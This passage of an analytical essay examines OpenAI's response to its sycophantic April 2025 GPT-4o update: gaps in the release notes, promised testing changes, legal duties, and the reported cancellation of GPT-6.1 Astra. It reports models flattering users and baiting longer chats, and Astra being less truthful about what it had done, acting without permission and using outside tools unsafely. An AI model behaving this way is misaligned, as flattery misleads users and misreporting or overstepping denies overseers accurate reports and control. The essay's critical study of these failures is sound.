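Neither list is complete. For the period from August 2024 to mid-August 2026, the ChatGPT list has 15 of the updates and the model list has 14, but only nine appear in both. Only the model list includes the withdrawal of o4-mini. An Urdu translation of the ChatGPT list, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, has an entry for the launch of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 that the English version lacks.

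The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many updates both lists missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches:

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{15 \times 14}{9} \approx 23$$

Here n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of updates in each list, and m is the number in both. The lists together contain 20 different updates for that period, so about three more may be missing. The method assumes that an update missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. That is doubtful, because if OpenAI did not want to announce a change, it would leave it out of both. Kirgis and colleagues note that many model updates happen silently, so the true number could be much higher.

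Withdrawals are also a poor measure of faults, because a company can repair a model by releasing a new version. On 16 March 2026, 13 days after launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which can draw people into longer conversations. That repair is counted as a successful update. The count also omits models that OpenAI stopped before release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled over safety concerns (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

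The count covers only one company, and another might be quicker or slower to withdraw a model with the same fault. A company that readily reverses updates will look worse on this measure than one that leaves faulty models in place. The products differ too. Grok answers in public, Bing's chatbot began with a restricted audience, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in private conversations.

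A simple calculation shows how much these gaps matter. The expected number of days a year on which people use a faulty version is

$$F = n \times p \times T$$

where n is the number of updates a year, p is the probability that an update is faulty and T is how many days a fault lasts. At OpenAI's recent pace of 11 updates a year, with a 1 in 21 chance of a fault lasting five days, F is 2.6 days. But if p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 24%, F could be anywhere from less than a tenth of a day to 13 days.

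A company that made two large releases a year and took ten days to correct each faulty one would have the same 2.6 faulty days a year if 13% of its releases were faulty. Nobody knows the real percentage, so the comparison could favour either policy.

Faults that a company leaves in place could matter more than all of these. The March version of GPT-4o, which was also too flattering, was ChatGPT's default for about 128 days in total, as long as 25 five-day episodes. Yet the count includes it among the 20 updates that OpenAI did not withdraw.

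## What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its two posts about the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it tests, approves and announces updates to ChatGPT. If it kept those promises, the people who used the April version at least helped protect later users. The table compares the main promises with the public record up to early December 2026. "Unknown" means that OpenAI has not published enough for an outsider to tell.

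| Promise | Later record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 | Kept |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception; no known case over personality | Partly kept |
| Give expert hands-on testing more weight | No known case in which testers' unease overruled good numbers | Unknown |
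| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | The model release notes mention none | Unknown |
| Announce even subtle updates | OpenAI announced many, but listed one change 25 days late | Partly kept |
| Explain each update's known limitations | A June 2025 voice update did; the style updates of 2026 did not | Partly kept |
| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight | No published measure or weight | Unknown |
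| Let users choose among personalities | Available since 2025 | Kept |

### Tests and rules

OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks in April 2025. On 7 August, 97 days after promising such a test, it published sycophancy scores for GPT-5. When it made GPT-5 warmer about a week later, it said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It has not said whether every small update gets the same test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods do not necessarily include a test for sycophancy.

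OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec to address the April update's faults more directly. In October 2025 it extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge someone's feelings without reinforcing a false belief. It also added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the chatbot. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. But the April update broke a rule that was already in the Model Spec, so the new rules will protect users only if OpenAI tests whether its models follow them and acts on the results.

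According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI now also searches conversations for talk of suicide or self-harm, and can alert parents whose children seem to be planning to hurt themselves. These searches could reveal some of the harm that nobody complains about.

Little is known about the alpha phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch. OpenAI promised it only "in some cases". It might have helped in April, because the people in the A/B test liked the new version while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Volunteers who want to give detailed feedback are probably more like the vocal users, and they can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-up.

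### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if it could not measure the problem precisely and the A/B test looked good. By September 2026 it had "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra, which the model had to pass before OpenAI's staff could use it.

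The best-known test of the new policy came later that month. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The decision interrupted a fast release schedule. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

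*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at persisting with a task, but less reliable at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. It also sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and getting it to persist through obstacles. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o had gone wrong in a similar way, by taking warmth, which people want, too far.

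News reports disagreed about whether the decision was final. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, whereas *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned flagship release because of how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI handles small personality updates. GPT-6.1 Astra could act on people's computers and might delete their files if it overstepped, and OpenAI gives models of that kind its strictest review. The April update was a routine change that OpenAI expected to be subtle.

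The decision was also easier because the measurements supported the researchers' concerns. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. In April 2025, the measurements looked good and only the testers were uneasy. OpenAI's promise was about that harder situation, and no public case shows how it now handles one. In August 2026, it released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol despite a significantly worse internal result on self-harm, after live experiments gave reassuring results. That may have been a sound decision, but it shows that a bad behaviour score doesn't automatically stop a launch.

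Outside pressure differed as well. Beaumont reported that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was pushing to slow the development of more autonomous systems. A company gets public credit for holding back a powerful model at such a moment, but it would have little reason to announce that it had dropped an overly flattering version, because it gets no credit for that. OpenAI may therefore have stopped some personality updates that nobody outside the company has heard of.

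In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes checks during research, before internal use, and before public release, and acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing releases. Its willingness to accept this delay makes the policy more credible. But the document is about frontier models, so it gives little information about how strictly OpenAI reviews a change of tone in an existing model.

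### Announcements and known limitations

OpenAI now announces some very small changes, such as its edits to system prompts in May 2025 and January 2026.

OpenAI did worse when it cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time on 10 January 2026. Its model release notes mention the cut only in an entry dated 4 February, when the company corrected a setting it had lowered by accident. OpenAI could have announced the other two reductions, which were deliberate, in advance. Users who noticed thinner answers would then have had an obvious place to look for the cause, and might have reported the accidental one sooner.

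At first, OpenAI kept its promise to explain limitations. When it updated ChatGPT's voice in June 2025, it warned of small drops in audio quality and unexpected changes in pitch. It also said the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music.

By 2026 such warnings had disappeared from the entries about style, and none of the five from January to May gives a known limitation. On 16 March, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers, which describes a fault in the old version but none in the new one. On 28 May, it wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant was easier to read and more natural. That entry also mentions the removal of canvas, a writing and coding tool, but no weakness in the replies.

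In April 2025, OpenAI could have published a note on the update's limitations, saying that some testers found the model's new manner slightly off and asking users to report replies that seemed too approving. People who received extravagant praise that weekend would then have had a reason to doubt it.

### User ratings and the growth target

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still a reward signal in training or, if they are, how much weight they have. OpenAI never promised to stop using them. On 29 April 2025 it said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and three days later it still described the ratings as often useful. OpenAI wrote in its entry for the GPT-5.3 Instant update of 3 March 2026 that the model "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That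 could mean that OpenAI trained the model on ratings, or that staff read complaints and changed the training examples.

OpenAI has not explained how it measures long-term satisfaction either. It made the January reduction in thinking time after observing that users preferred faster replies, which suggests that immediate preferences still matter a great deal. Users notice the speed of an answer immediately, but may discover a mistake in it weeks later or never.

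OpenAI's promise of more personalities is easier to check, since users can now choose styles such as "candid" or "friendly" and adjust how warm ChatGPT is. This helps people who dislike praise, but it protects poorly against sycophancy because those who most want agreement can choose the friendliest setting. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described flattering advice as objective, so many users may not realise they need a franker setting.

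Within months, commercial pressure was working against these changes. Four people with access to OpenAI's internal messages told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees in October 2025. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

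OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without flattery, for example with faster answers or better search. But users of the April version had been more likely to return each day, and that result helped get a faulty model released. A person who spends hours every day discussing a delusion with ChatGPT counts towards the target as much as someone who uses it for work. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure by saying that people returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but the April update had shown that people also come back for other reasons.

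The same month, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better and added the new rules on delusions and reliance. Altman also announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. OpenAI was strengthening its protections while trying to win back users who found the safer model cold. It has not shown that a bad sycophancy score can stop a launch, which matters more when the company has a growth target.

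### Legal duties for an update of this size

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that a private company should not make such a decision. New laws leave decisions about personality updates to the company too. Neither California's nor the EU's rules would clearly have required a report on the flattery. Neither applied in April 2025, since the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began that August and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026.

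The California law requires developers of very large models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Retraining a model's personality might count as a substantial modification. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and OpenAI has not published how many GPT-4o's training used. Even if the law had applied, the report would have covered matters such as intended uses and catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could have completed it without mentioning flattery.

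Plans for managing catastrophic risks are poorly suited to the harm sycophancy causes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that twelve companies have published such plans and that new laws increasingly make them part of companies' reporting duties. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Harm spread across thousands of private conversations would rarely fit that definition, even if the total harm were large.

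The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. For the most capable models, signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation and report incidents of serious harm to a person's mental health. A signatory might therefore have to file a report if it learned that an update had led to such harm, but it would not have to do so merely because a new version flattered people. Consumer protection law, which the states suing OpenAI rely on, may be more useful here.

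### Whether the extra process was excessive

Rohit Krishnan, an essayist who writes about AI, worried that OpenAI was adding too much process for a fault that it had fixed so fast. The main cost of extra checks is that good updates arrive later. Suppose a check takes d days and catches a share c of faulty updates, a proportion p of updates are faulty, and each fault would otherwise last T days. The check is worthwhile if

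$$\frac{h}{b} > \frac{(1-p)\,d}{p\,c\,T}$$

where h is the harm from one day with a faulty version and b is the benefit from one day with a good update. OpenAI withdrew one of its 21 listed updates, so take p as 1/21, and assume that the check catches 80% of faults.

| Length of the check | How long the fault would last | Harm per faulty day needed to justify the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 5 days | 10 times the daily benefit of a good update |
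| Half a day | 5 days | 2.5 times |
| 2 days | 128 days | 0.4 times |

Krishnan's objection is strongest when a check is slow and users notice the fault quickly, and weak when users tolerate the fault. The last row uses 128 days, which is how long the March version, also too flattering, was ChatGPT's default. In that case, even a two-day check is worthwhile if a day with a faulty update does at least about 40% as much harm as a day with a good update does good.

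The new process does not seem to have slowed OpenAI's routine updates, which came more often after April 2025 than before. Scoring a few hundred replies for sycophancy takes hours, and OpenAI can list known limitations in a paragraph. Blocking a launch because testers feel uneasy could cause much more delay, since such warnings may often be false alarms. OpenAI could limit that delay by giving staff a fixed time, perhaps two days, to find out what is bothering the testers before deciding whether to launch.
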